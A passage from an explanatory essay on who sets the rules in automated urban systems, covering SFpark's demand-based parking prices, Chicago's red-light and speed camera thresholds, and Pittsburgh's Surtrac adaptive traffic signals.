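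Those new meters also complicate the comparison. Drivers in the pilot areas gained card payment, longer time limits and live information about free spaces along with the new prices, so the table reflects all of these changes together. They had also reported much longer searches before the pilot, which left more room for improvement. The agency warned that Downtown and the Civic Center had no equivalent among the control areas, and that the city was recovering from a recession. It was evaluating its own programme, though SFMTA's *Pilot Evaluation* page provides the data and a separate federal evaluation.

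Pierce and Shoup asked a narrower question, how strongly drivers responded to price. They examined 5,294 price changes from the first year and calculated the elasticity of demand for each:

*elasticity = percentage change in occupancy / percentage change in price*

On one block of Drumm Street, the price rose from $3.50 to $4.50 and occupancy fell from 98 to 86 per cent. Measured against the midpoint of each pair of numbers, the price rose 25 per cent and occupancy fell 13 per cent, an elasticity of about −0.5. The average elasticity over all the price changes was −0.4, so a 10 per cent price rise went with a 4 per cent fall in occupancy.

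Results varied widely from block to block. On one block of Van Ness Avenue, occupancy rose from 33 to 47 per cent after a price cut from $3.00 to $2.75, but fell to 20 per cent after another 25-cent cut. Cheaper parking does not drive people away, so something else must have changed. Pierce and Shoup concluded that planners would never be able to predict the right price for every block, and that trial and error was the best method.

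Their average has a weakness that comes from the pricing rule. The agency raises the price on a block that has been unusually full, and such a block often empties a little whatever happens to the price. Suppose a block normally averages 75 per cent occupancy, but a run of restaurant parties pushes it to 92. The price rises from $3.00 to $3.25, the parties end, and occupancy returns to 75. The formula gives an elasticity of about −2.5, although no driver reacted to the price. In a critical comment on the study, Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire (2013) found no short-term effect from individual price changes.

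The same three researchers then evaluated the first two years in *Is the Curb 80% Full or 20% Empty?* (2014), using hourly sensor data from 256 pilot blocks and 55 control blocks. They measured how far each block's occupancy was outside the target band, controlling for lasting differences between blocks and for citywide trends. Each price change moved a block's occupancy 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points closer to the band, or 1 to 2 points after ten changes. When they excluded the business district and the tourist waterfront, which had no good match among the control areas, the effect was about a quarter as large.

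In the researchers' data, the share of time that blocks were more than 90 per cent full rose from about 11 to 16 per cent in the pilot areas and from 12 to 17 per cent in the control areas, whereas the agency had reported a fall in the pilot areas. The difference may arise because the researchers gave more weight to blocks where more drivers arrived, and because the two studies did not use identical blocks and hours. Millard-Ball and colleagues think that the growing economy was filling the streets and that parking would have been even harder without SFpark. Their regression supports this, but few drivers could have noticed a benefit that appears only in comparison with what would have happened without the programme.

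Sensors cannot show who is cruising, so the researchers simulated drivers looking for a space. Each simulated driver arrives at a block, which is full with a probability estimated from the sensor data. If it is full, the driver turns at random into a connecting block and tries again, for up to 30 blocks. By this estimate, SFpark cut cruising by about half compared with what would have happened without it, though the researchers call this result less certain than the one on occupancy. The average simulated driver in the pilot areas cruised only 0.13 of a block, or about 14 metres. The researchers regard this figure as a lower limit. City surveyors who followed fixed routes until they found a space had averaged 0.75 of a block.

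The new prices may also have mattered less than having a meter at all. When the SFMTA put meters on streets that had none, the share of time those streets were too full fell from 90 to 15 per cent.

### Objections

Higher parking prices are hardest on people with low incomes. Pierce and Shoup reply that 30 per cent of San Francisco households have no car, that the city spends its meter revenue on public transport, and that varied prices let drivers save money by walking a few blocks. They accuse car owners of using the poor as "human shields" to defend cheap parking. Their argument is good when it compares drivers as a group with bus passengers, but it does little to justify charging the full price to a cleaner who has to bring equipment by car to an expensive block, since the rule makes no allowance for income.

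When the programme went citywide, critics compared it to the surge pricing of ride-hailing apps and worried about an $8 hourly rate. SFBay's *Demand-based parking to stretch citywide in 2018* quoted the reply: "Surge pricing only goes up. Demand responsive pricing goes down." But ride-hailing prices also come down when demand falls. SFMTA's *San Francisco Adopts Demand-Responsive Pricing Program to Make Parking Easier* gave a better answer, reporting that the latest adjustment had left prices unchanged at 81 per cent of meters in the pilot areas.

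California lets anyone with a disabled placard park free at meters for as long as they like, and SFpark's staff blamed widespread abuse of placards for drivers' weak responses to price. On blocks where drivers paid for at least 85 per cent of the occupied time, the amount of time that occupancy was within the target band doubled. Michigan dealt with the problem by limiting free parking to people with severe disabilities. It had issued 500,000 placards under the old rules, but only 10,000 people applied for the new kind. San Francisco's transport board could not do the same because the exemption is state law.

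Average occupancy is also an imperfect guide to whether a driver can park. Imagine a block that is 40 per cent full for an hour, completely full for the next hour and 70 per cent full for a third. The average is 70 per cent, so the price stays the same. But more people arrive at busy times. If 4 drivers come in the first hour, 20 in the second and 8 in the third, then

*share who find the block full = 20 / (4 + 20 + 8) = 62.5%*

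A block that was empty half the time and full the other half would average 50 per cent occupancy and get a price cut, although nearly everyone who wanted to park there found it full. A block with few spaces also fills up more often than one with many spaces and the same average.

The SFMTA's separate prices for different times of day and its target below 85 per cent reduce this problem but do not remove it. Millard-Ball and colleagues suggest setting a different target for each block, or adjusting prices according to how often a block is full. Either would probably serve drivers better, but the rule would be harder to explain and to check, because a resident can count the cars on a block but would need a continuous record to know how often it filled up.

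Few cities could expect a grant like the $18 million in federal money that the pilot, with its sensors, had relied on. San Francisco shut the sensors down after the pilot and began estimating occupancy from meter payments instead, which Streetsblog SF's *All Meters Now SFpark-Ready, More Demand-Based Parking Pricing to Come* (2015) described as slightly less accurate. The change makes the system cheaper but a little less open, because payments do not record placard holders or people who fail to pay, and the agency has to estimate how many such cars there are before it can apply the rule.

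### Why politicians could supervise it

SFpark moved the politics of parking from prices to the rule that sets them. Pierce and Shoup say it helps to "depoliticize" parking, because demand sets the price and a wish for more revenue no longer justifies an increase, but somebody still has to choose the occupancy band, the price ceiling and the charging hours. During the pilot, most meters stopped charging at 6 p.m., so a driver who arrived at 5 could pay for one hour and stay all night. Millard-Ball and colleagues found that in most districts cruising jumped as soon as the meters stopped. Occupancy readings could not extend the charging hours, so officials had to propose a change and defend it.

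That choice is fairly easy to argue about because the system behind it is simple. A supervisor who hears a complaint about one street needs only its old price and occupancy to work out what the new price should be. If the agency charges something else, it has made a mistake or used one of its exceptions. If the price is correct but seems unfair, the supervisor knows which number to ask the board to change. Errors also do little harm, since a wrong reading costs drivers an extra 25 cents an hour and the next round can reverse it.

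A system that learned from data could keep some of these protections. Pierce and Shoup wanted SFpark to predict demand rather than react to it, so that Christmas crowds would not raise prices in January. Using averages from earlier years would do this, and residents could still check the arithmetic. If the agency instead let a model trained on payments, weather and events choose each price, the board could still publish the target, keep the floor and ceiling, and forbid any change of more than 25 cents. A bad forecast could then do little harm before the next round, and everyone could see whether the block had filled up.

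But nobody could recompute the price by hand. A resident with a complaint would need the model and its data to check the price, and might learn only that the model had produced it. An auditor could test whether the model met its target across hundreds of blocks, which would help the board but wouldn't explain the price to the person who paid it.

The limit on each step also works because a price can change by a small amount. By contrast, a small change in the threshold for a penalty can determine whether a driver pays the whole fine or nothing.

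## Who sets the threshold for a fine from Chicago's traffic cameras

A driver who passes a speed camera near a Chicago school at 35 miles an hour, where the limit is 30, is not fined. From 36 to 40 the car's owner owes $35, and at 41 the fine rises to $100. The city has lowered two thresholds for its cameras since 2014. Transport officials lowered the red-light threshold without an announcement and restored it the same year. The mayor lowered the speeding threshold through her budget, and the city council later voted to keep the lower threshold.

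### From the camera to the ticket

Chicago began using red-light cameras in 2003. An Australian company, Redflex Traffic Systems, operated them until Xerox State & Local Solutions took sole charge in February 2014. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) describes how an event at an intersection leads to a fine.

1. Radar tracks approaching cars. If one is travelling at 13 miles an hour or more as the light turns red, the system takes two photographs and saves 12 seconds of video. It also records the car's speed and how long the yellow light lasted.
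2. A reviewer at Xerox checks this evidence against written "business rules". The front tyres must be behind the stop line in the first photograph, the rear tyres must be past it in the second, and the car must continue through the junction.
3. A reviewer at IBM, which has a separate contract with the city, checks the same evidence against the same rules and types in the number plate again.
4. IBM obtains the owner's address, and a printing company posts the ticket.
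5. The owner can pay or go before an administrative law judge, who decides whether a violation was more likely than not.

Two people review the evidence before the city fines anyone. They can catch a misread plate or a funeral procession, but not a bad rule, because they check the evidence against that rule. The judge is the only reviewer from outside this process, and few cases reach one. Owners contested 4.6 per cent of the 4.1 million tickets issued from 2007 to 2013, and won about a tenth of those challenges.

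The city paid Xerox a flat rate for each camera system, so the company had no direct reason to want more tickets. The city could also deduct money if more than 10 per cent of the violations Xerox forwarded proved unusable.

### From 3.0 to 2.9 seconds

Federal guidance recommends a yellow light of three to six seconds. Chicago uses three seconds where the speed limit is 30 mph or lower and four on faster streets. But TheNewspaper.com, a site hostile to traffic cameras, reports in *Illinois Appellate Court Again Sides With Short Yellow Times* (2018) that a yellow set to 3.0 seconds in Chicago could last from 2.89 to 3.12 seconds.

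While Redflex ran the cameras, the city told the company to reject any case where the yellow light was recorded at under 3.0 seconds. After Xerox replaced Redflex, the city told Xerox to accept cases with a yellow light of 2.9 seconds.

A tenth of a second mattered because the threshold was in the middle of the readings. Suppose, for simplicity, that yellow times are spread evenly between 2.89 and 3.12 seconds. Then

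*share below 3.0 = (3.00 − 2.89) / (3.12 − 2.89) = 48%*

while only 4 per cent fall below 2.9. Under the old rule the city would throw out nearly half its cases, and under the new one almost none. Xerox's software also cut off extra digits instead of rounding, so a yellow of 2.999 seconds went into the record as 2.9.

Real signals probably stay closer to their setting than this, but the effect was still large. The transportation department counted about 77,000 tickets in 2014 with a recorded yellow light of 2.9 seconds, according to Brockway (2014) in *City Watchdog Slams Management of Red-Light Camera Program*. At $100 each, they came to $7.7 million. The city had issued about 572,000 red-light tickets in all of 2013.

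Chicago changed which red-light cases it would accept. The inspector general found no sign that the city had also altered the lights at the junctions under investigation, so the headline of the ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* is misleading.

That distinction helps the city's defence. Streetsblog Chicago's *CDOT Tells Council Improved Red Light Cameras Might Mean More Tickets* (2014) argued that a tenth of a second, less than half the time it takes to blink, does not decide whether a driver can stop. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 4.4 feet in that time. Under the City of Chicago's later *Automated Red-Light Camera Enforcement Violation Processing Methods & Criteria* (2018), the camera records a car only if the light has been red for at least 0.3 seconds when the car enters the junction. A driver ticketed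 after a 2.9-second yellow would therefore have entered at least 3.2 seconds after the yellow began, and would have run the red even if the yellow had lasted a full three seconds. If the same allowance applied in 2014, this was true of all 77,000 ticketed drivers.

The department's stated reason was weaker. It relied on an industry standard that lets a signal controller stray from its setting by up to 0.1 seconds. That standard covers the accuracy of the equipment, not whether 2.9 seconds satisfies a three-second minimum. If the department wanted to keep those cases, it could have programmed the lights for 3.2 seconds, so that ordinary variation never took them below three.

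### How the change came out

The problem emerged at a hearing in August 2014, before any auditor had exposed it. Barnet Fagel, a video specialist who helps drivers fight tickets, was challenging five tickets at once. Drivers usually argue such cases without lawyers, but the city sent three, along with several officials. Brockway (2014), in *City Yellow Lights Too Short, Judge Says Before Tossing Red-Light Tickets*, reported that the judge, Robert Sussman, dismissed the two red-light tickets. Sussman said that 60 to 70 per cent of such tickets were showing yellows under three seconds, and that he had noticed this only since Xerox took over. He said the city maintained that it hadn't changed anything, but it had changed the rule for issuing tickets, though not the lights themselves.

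Other judges were also dismissing tickets, and the city's Law Department responded by trying to arrange training on yellow-light times for the hearings department. On 22 September the transportation department told Xerox to temporarily stop processing the short-yellow cases. The inspector general's October review suggested that the department reject such cases or at least publish its policy. By 28 October, the three-second minimum was permanently back in place, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Statement to City Council Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety* (2014).

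The inspector general had been looking into something else. The Chicago Tribune had found sudden, unexplained jumps in tickets at 12 junctions, and the mayor and council had asked for a review. It showed how little the department watched its vendor:

- At 119th and Halsted, the speed that triggers the camera fell from 15 miles an hour to as low as 5 for about seven weeks in 2011, which produced 1,618 extra tickets. A Redflex technician inspected the site during those weeks and noted no problem with the setting.
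- At Kimball, Lincoln and McCormick, a broken detector missed an estimated 45,444 violations over four and a half years. The Tribune's "spikes" there were the few days when it worked.

Department staff said they saw their job as keeping the cameras running, so they focused on cameras that issued few or no tickets. They did not study the results of hearings, where a bad rule was most likely to show up. Much of the evidence was also gone. Redflex had stored some maintenance records on roadside computers, and Xerox wiped the hard drives to reuse them.

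The gaps were especially awkward because federal prosecutors had charged the programme's former manager with taking bribes from Redflex. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had rigged the cameras to raise more money, but could not rule it out. In Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014), Inspector General Joseph Ferguson said he had seen no intent to do anything "nefarious or unfair".

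The official who chose 2.9 seconds remains unidentified. The inspector general's report says only that "the City directed Xerox". Scott Waguespack, an alderman who had pushed for the investigation, asked Brockway who had made the choice and whether it was "a money decision or a safety decision". According to TheNewspaper.com, Mayor Rahm Emanuel considered refunds but decided against them. In 2018 an appellate court rejected a lawsuit over the short yellow lights, treating the claim that they had lasted less than three seconds as speculation.

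### How long a yellow light should last

The argument over a tenth of a second drew attention from a bigger number, the three seconds themselves. The Institute of Transportation Engineers uses a formula based on how long a driver needs to stop. At speed *V*, with a reaction time *t* and a comfortable rate of braking *a*, a car needs a distance of *tV + V²/2a*. A driver closer than that when the light changes has to carry on, and at speed *V* will take up to

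*Y = t + V / 2a*

seconds to reach the junction. WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* (2022) applied the formula to a level street with a 30-mile-an-hour limit. It allowed one second to react, braking of 10 feet per second squared, and a typical speed 7 miles an hour over the limit, or about 54 feet per second. The answer was 3.7 seconds. Chicago's yellow was therefore short by seven times the amount in dispute in 2014.

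Davey Warren, a former federal traffic engineer, told WBEZ that one more second of yellow would cut violations by 50 to 60 per cent and crashes by 35 to 40 per cent. The City of Chicago says on its *Red Light Camera Enforcement* page that drivers would soon learn to treat the extra time as more green. The city also holds every direction at red for one or two seconds after the yellow, longer than the 0.47 seconds engineers would recommend at the junction WBEZ examined. Warren thought the combined yellow and all-red time was probably safe, but that the split between them was "entrapping drivers". A driver who would have crossed legally on a longer yellow gets a ticket, even though nobody is in greater danger.

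The same department manages the cameras and sets the timing of the traffic lights, and that timing determines how many violations there are. No reviewer at Xerox or IBM could have raised this issue.

### From 10 to 6 miles an hour

Chicago's speed cameras operate within an eighth of a mile of parks and schools. They used to trigger a $35 fine at 10 miles an hour over the limit and a $100 fine at 11 or more. Mayor Lori Lightfoot lowered the threshold for the $35 fine to 6 miles an hour over. The council approved the change as part of the 2021 budget, and the new fines began on 1 March 2021, after a warning period.

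Most speeding is slight, so a lower threshold reaches into a much larger group of drivers. Imagine that 1,000 cars pass a camera at 6 or more miles an hour over the limit, and that each extra mile an hour leaves 30 per cent fewer of them:

*cars at k or more over = 1,000 × 0.7^(k − 6)*

| Speed over the limit | Cars | Fines from 10 over | Fines from 6 over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mph | 300 | $0 | $10,500 |
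| 7 mph | 210 | $0 | $7,350 |
| 8 mph | 147 | $0 | $5,145 |
| 9 mph | 103 | $0 | $3,605 |
| 10 mph | 72 | $2,520 | $2,520 |
| 11 mph or more | 168 | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | $19,320 | $45,920 |

If nobody slows down, tickets rise from 240 to 1,000 and revenue more than doubles, with 63 per cent of it coming from $35 tickets.

Chicago's first year looked similar. The Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group opposed to the change, reports in *Lightfoot allies delay speed camera vote* that $35 tickets made up $59 million of the $89 million total in 2021, or 66 per cent. It also reports 2.8 million tickets, which would come to $98 million even at $35 each, more than the total it gives. The count may include warnings, or the total may include only fines that people paid.

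Anthony Beale, a South Side alderman, proposed restoring the old threshold. He called the new fines a cash grab that fell hardest on Black and Latino residents, while Lightfoot said they made the streets safer at a time when drivers were killing more pedestrians. In June 2022 the council's finance committee backed Beale 16 to 15. WTTW News' *Vote to Roll Back $35 Tickets for Drivers* (2022) reported that an ally of the mayor then used a procedural rule to delay the full council's vote until July. Advocates for pedestrians and cyclists lobbied undecided members during the delay, according to WTTW News' *City Council Rejects Push to Roll Back $35 Tickets for Drivers* (2022). The council kept the 6 mph threshold by a vote of 26 to 18.

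### Crashes and unequal fines

The council had little direct evidence on whether fining drivers at 6 miles an hour over the limit instead of 10 helps, which is a separate question from whether cameras prevent crashes. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a University of Illinois Chicago report for the mayor's office and the transportation department, examined the safety and fairness of the whole camera programme. It is dated 10 January 2022, so it could inform the July vote, but the fines at 6 miles an hour over had begun ten months earlier.

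City data also leave it unclear whether the lower threshold made streets safer. WBEZ (2024) reported 165 fatal traffic crashes in 2021, 150 in 2022 and 148 in 2023. The lower threshold may have contributed to the fall, but it was in force for most of 2021, the worst year, and driving habits were already changing after the pandemic. WBEZ's analysis of camera data found that violations rose sharply as soon as the threshold dropped and that drivers had still not fully adjusted three years later. This weakens the safety case, which depends on drivers slowing down, and means that the city keeps collecting revenue from the fines. A better test would compare speeds and crashes near the cameras, before and after March 2021, with those on similar streets without cameras.

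The evidence for red-light cameras is older and somewhat better. Streetsblog Chicago cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which the rate of fatal red-light crashes fell by 35 per cent in 14 cities with cameras and by 14 per cent in cities without them. Chicago's own figures are less persuasive. By 2022, right-angle crashes near its cameras, the kind the cameras should prevent, had fallen to 55 per cent of their 2005 level, but crashes of all kinds there had fallen to 56 per cent. Something other than the cameras may therefore explain much of the improvement. The city also says it puts cameras at junctions with bad crash records, and a junction chosen after a bad run tends to improve even if nobody does anything.

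ProPublica has reported since 2018 that Chicago's tickets disproportionately hurt Black motorists and have sent tens of thousands of them into bankruptcy. Its reporting covers parking and other tickets as well as camera tickets, so it does not isolate the effect of the 6 mph threshold. It does explain why a $35 fine was so contentious, since a household that cannot pay the first ticket may soon owe far more.

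Illinois Policy Institute's *Chicago's South Side gets over 3X tickets per red-light cam* found a large difference between areas in tickets per camera in the year to May 2025, but the South Side had only seven junctions with red-light cameras, compared with 46 on the North Side. Tickets per camera also depend on how many cars pass, and drivers don't always live where they are ticketed. A fair comparison would need each car owner's home area and a measure of how much people there drive.

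The council could have separated safety from revenue by keeping the threshold at 6 miles an hour over the limit and lowering the fine, or by sending a warning for a first offence. In the invented example, a $10 fine for cars going 6 to 9 miles an hour over would raise $7,600 instead of $26,600. Most of the safety benefit would remain if drivers respond mainly to getting a ticket at all, but not if they respond to the amount.

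### When a purchase makes policy

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that governments buying software often make policy without noticing it. Purchasing law in the United States aims at a good price and fair competition between bidders, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. By contrast, agencies deciding how the government treats people must generally give reasons, consult experts and let the public take part. A system bought under purchasing law can contain such decisions, including how many wrongly accused people to accept for each offender caught, without any of those steps.

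Mulligan and Bamberger's leading example is COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. When a defendant challenged its use, the state's highest court could not establish how the program took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that state officials had ever discussed the matter, and concluded that the officials had left it to the vendor.

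Chicago's 2.9-second threshold raised the same problem without machine learning or a hidden model. The threshold was one number in the city's instructions to its contractor, and it changed when the city switched contractors, with no public notice or vote. The city employees managing the contract changed the threshold while judges and the public still believed it was three seconds. Redflex and Xerox both followed the city's instructions, which the inspector general's report could establish because the rule was simple enough to state in a sentence. Ferguson told the council's committee that governments can treat outsourcing as "an occasion for neglecting program management responsibilities".

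Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to justify such choices in public before they take effect. That would probably have been enough here, because someone would have had to sign the decision and explain why a tolerance for equipment should count against drivers, and the judges would have learned of the change before they heard cases based on it.

Mulligan and Bamberger's argument applies much less to the speed cameras. Elected politicians approved the 6 mph threshold rather than acquiring it through a purchase, residents could read it, and the council fought over it for months before a recorded vote. But the original decision was part of a budget, so a member who disliked the new fines had to weigh them against everything else the city was paying for. Including the threshold in the budget also encouraged people to see it as a source of money. A separate ordinance, with estimates of how many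 crashes it would prevent and who would pay the fines, would have been closer to the reasoned decision they describe. It might well have passed, since the council kept the threshold when it later voted on it alone.

A full policymaking process for every setting would be slow, and The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that Mulligan and Bamberger do not ask for one with every technology purchase. For cameras, a workable rule would require public notice of any change that affects who gets a fine, including changes to the yellow-light minimum, the trigger speed and the speeding threshold, but not the brand of radar.

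The rules Chicago published in 2018 state the 3.0-second minimum for yellow lights, so drivers can compare it with the time printed on the evidence photographs. Since 2015 the transportation department has had to hold a public meeting before it installs, removes or relocates a red-light camera, though the city's description of that ordinance does not mention changes to the settings. The cameras kept operating under extensions of Xerox's 2013 contract as the vendor became Conduent and then Modaxo.

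The speeding threshold is still 6 miles an hour over the limit. In January 2025 the council set up a working group of city departments, aldermen's offices and non-profit groups to look for a fairer and more effective system. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Equity In Enforcement Working Group* (2025), the group reported that September, with 16 recommendations on the speed cameras. The council can also change the speed at which fines begin by changing the speed limit. In 2024 some members were considering cutting the limit by 5 miles an hour. On a street where it fell from 30 to 25, fines would begin at 31 miles an hour instead of 36.

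## Whose delay counts in traffic signals in Pittsburgh and Hangzhou

Whoever times a city's traffic signals decides how to divide the waiting, because giving one street a green light means stopping traffic on another. Most cities set signal times in advance. In 2012 Pittsburgh began to let software called Surtrac adjust some of its signals from second to second. In 2016 the Chinese city of Hangzhou and the technology company Alibaba began City Brain, a much larger system that also manages traffic. Surtrac's designers set out to minimize the total delay to vehicles. That total counts a full bus the same as a car carrying only its driver, and it leaves out people waiting to cross on foot.

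### How engineers time a signal

Engineers group movements that can safely happen together, such as northbound and southbound traffic, into phases. The cycle is the time a signal takes to run through all its phases once, and the split is how the green time is divided among them. In a 60-second cycle, the main street might get 35 seconds of green and the side street 15, with the other 10 going to yellow and all-red periods.

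The offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. Junctions in Surtrac's first test area were 272 feet apart on average, which a car at 30 miles an hour covers in about six seconds. With a six-second offset, a car that left one junction as the light turned green would reach the next as that light turned green.

A conventional signal follows a plan that engineers based on expected traffic, often with separate versions for rush hour. Some signals also have detectors that allow small changes, such as keeping the main street green until a car arrives on the side street. Adaptive control measures approaching traffic and keeps revising the plan. According to the Surtrac patent, *Smart and scalable urban signal networks*, the most successful earlier adaptive systems used average flows to adjust the cycle length, the split of green time and the offset between neighboring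 signals over several minutes. Surtrac has no set cycle and plans each green period around the vehicles on their way.

### How Surtrac works

Stephen Smith, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had spent nearly 30 years on scheduling problems such as supply chains before he turned to traffic lights. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, describe a network with no central controller. A computer at each junction makes its own plan and repeats these steps every one or two seconds:

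1. Cameras count vehicles at the stop line and farther up the road. The computer estimates when each vehicle will arrive and keeps a running total of the queue.
2. It groups vehicles that are close together into clusters, and treats a queue at a red light as one cluster. Planning for a few clusters takes far less computing than considering a change of lights at every moment.
3. It searches for the order of clusters that causes the least total delay. When two partial schedules have served the same clusters, it can drop the worse one.
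4. It either extends the present green, by as little as one second in the original trial, or moves to the next phase.
5. It sends the next junction a forecast of the vehicles it expects to release. That junction adds the travel time and includes those vehicles in its own plan.

A junction may change its plan just after sending a forecast, which can make the forecast wrong until the next round corrects it. A junction can also end a green light early when a queue on another approach is about to back up into the junction behind it.

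The third step contains the objective function. For each cluster, let *n* be the number of vehicles, *a* the time it reaches the junction and *s* the time it can start to cross. The computer looks for the smallest

*total delay = sum of n × (s − a)*

In an invented example, the main street has the green light. Ten cars will arrive there in 5 seconds and take 20 seconds to pass. Two cars are already waiting on the side street. A green light there must last at least 15 seconds, and each change of lights takes 5 seconds.

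| Order | Delay to the ten cars | Delay to the two cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street first | 10 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 60 |
| Side street first | 10 × 20 = 200 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 210 |

The main street goes first. If more clusters of vehicles kept arriving there, the two drivers on the side street could wait much longer, but a maximum green time limits their wait. The ordinary signal controller enforces that maximum, along with the minimum green and the yellow, even while Surtrac is running. However, switching Surtrac on also raises the maximums so that it can hold a green longer, which weakens the side street's protection. Engineers can easily go back to the old settings, which stay in a separate part of the controller's memory.

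### The 2012 trial

Surtrac began at nine junctions in East Liberty, a neighbourhood where redevelopment had changed the traffic. The city told TribLive that the hospital group UPMC and local foundations provided about $1.3 million of the pilot's funding, and government grants provided about $500,000.

To test it, the developers timed drives along the 12 busiest routes through the area, using a phone app to record the car's position. They made 13 runs under the old signals and 13 under Surtrac, spread over four periods of the day. U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* dates the first set to March 2012 and the second to June. These were the average changes, weighted by traffic:

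| Period | Travel time | Number of stops | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | −30% | −29% | −48% |
| Midday | −33% | −53% | −50% |
| Afternoon rush | −23% | −9% | −36% |
| Evening | −18% | −35% | −28% |
| Overall | −26% | −31% | −41% |

The developers also reported a 21 per cent fall in emissions, which they calculated from a model of fuel use.

These are large improvements, and the old signals were not especially bad. Engineers had optimised the rush-hour plans for eight of the nine with commercial software only a year earlier. Traffic was about 5 per cent heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's task harder. But at midday, when Surtrac did best, those eight signals had previously run without coordination. The ninth had used a single fixed plan at all hours until the trial gave it cameras and a link to the others. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better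 equipment and coordination, which a city could get without Surtrac.

The developers tested their own system, with few runs and no comparison area, and the federal summary repeats their results. They measured only cars on busy routes. A pedestrian or a driver on a minor side street could have waited twice as long without affecting any number in the table. Only eight of the 12 busy routes improved during each rush hour and in the evening. The federal summary adds that the routes that got worse were generally those the old plans had favoured, and that no route got worse in all four periods.

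The city planned a fairer comparison when it expanded the network in 2015. Morris (2015) reported in Fortune that the city would first retime the additional lights by conventional methods, so that Surtrac would be compared with up-to-date signal plans. Seven years later, Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* still quoted the results from the nine original junctions, although the network had grown to 50.

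### Counting people instead of vehicles

Suppose a bus with 40 people on board approaches a light that is about to turn red. Holding the green would save the bus 30 seconds and make 15 cars on the cross street, each with only a driver, wait 10 seconds longer.

| | Delay saved | Delay added | Hold the green? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle counts once | 1 × 30 = 30 | 15 × 10 = 150 | no |
| Each person counts once | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 15 × 10 = 150 | yes |

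Only the weight on the bus differs between the two rows. Holding the green for a bus of weight *w* is worthwhile when 30*w* is more than 150, which means *w* must be more than 5. A city that counted people would therefore hold this light for a bus with six people on board, but not for one with four.

To weight each bus exactly by its passengers, the signal needs a count of the people on board. A simpler rule would give every bus a fixed weight of, say, 20. Passengers would lose little at rush hour, but late at night the signal would delay 15 drivers for a bus carrying three people, and the drivers would lose more time than the people on the bus saved.

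Signals can already favour buses, though the average saving is smaller than in the example. In a six-month trial at four junctions in East Palo Alto, delay fell by 40 seconds for northbound buses but only 7 seconds for southbound ones, according to C/CAG (2022), an association of local governments in California. METRO Magazine reports that buses in Boston saved an average of 16 seconds each when passing through three junctions with adjusted signals. One bus can still save 30 seconds at a single light by catching the end of a green instead of waiting through the next red.

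Surtrac could work this way too. Mobility Lab, a transport research group, says the system can increase the flow of vehicles or of people, "depending on how it is programmed". In Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022), ten years after the first signals went live, Karen Lightman of Carnegie Mellon described a plan to connect buses to the system as part of its expansion and give priority to vehicles carrying many people.

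Counting passengers still leaves out pedestrians. Suppose 20 people are waiting to cross in the example, and holding the green makes each of them wait 10 seconds longer. That adds 200 person-seconds of delay, for a total of 350. Holding the green for the full bus is still worthwhile because it saves 1,200 person-seconds. With only 10 people on the bus, it would save 300 and so increase total delay. Software that cannot detect the pedestrians would count only 150 person-seconds of added delay and hold the green anyway.

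### The people the cameras did not count

Pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh noticed early that they were waiting longer at corners while cars idled less, according to Popular Science. Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling and walking group BikePGH, told The Pitt News that pressing the walk button did not seem to bring the light any sooner. He thought this encouraged jaywalking. These are impressions, and the trial had collected no data that could confirm or contradict them.

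Nick Ross, the city's chief traffic engineer, told Popular Science that the first version was "very good at moving cars" but had flaws common to adaptive systems. The cameras pointed at vehicles, and the formula had no term for anyone else. Correcting only one of these would achieve nothing, because the formula would ignore pedestrian counts if it had no term for them, and even a large weight for pedestrians would be multiplied by zero if no sensor counted them.

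Around 2019, the developers upgraded all 50 junctions at the request of the city's Department of Mobility and Infrastructure. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* says that the upgrade coordinates the walk signal with the traffic signal. Based on a preliminary analysis of selected junctions, it forecasts that the walk signal will last 20 to 70 per cent longer. A longer walk signal helps people who reach the kerb during a green but does not bring the next green any sooner.

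The developers have also looked for ways to count people. Smith says that his scheduling model applies equally to pedestrians, and that bicycle lanes can be treated like any other lane. Pedestrians are hard to detect, however, because they stop, turn round and change direction. In 2018 his laboratory made a prototype app, PedPal, that lets pedestrians with disabilities ask a signal for enough time to cross. The app is useful for that purpose, but using it to count pedestrians in general would favour people who have it over everyone else at the same corner.

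Pittsburgh also tested cameras that detect pedestrians. At a tight corner, a camera cannot determine which street a person wants to cross, according to *City of Pittsburgh* (Thompson-Graves, 2022), slides from a consulting engineer on the city's project. The slides propose requesting both walk signals, then cancelling the second if the person has gone by the time it is due. The cameras could also extend a phase while someone was still in the crossing.

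According to the same slides, most signals in Pittsburgh already ran on "pedestrian recall", where the walk signal comes up every cycle without anyone pressing a button. Streetsblog NYC (2018) argued for this as a general rule, with the button used only to make the walk signal come sooner. Recall sometimes makes drivers wait at an empty crossing, but it protects people the cameras miss, because it is a constraint that does not depend on a count. Replacing it with detection would save drivers some time, but any camera failure could leave a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

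### Who could change the settings in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon had an agreement with the city to operate Surtrac on some of the city's signals, according to Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, an entry in a register of regional transport systems. Smith and Greg Barlow, a former researcher in his laboratory, founded Rapid Flow Technologies to sell Surtrac. They chose the first weights as part of the scheduling model.

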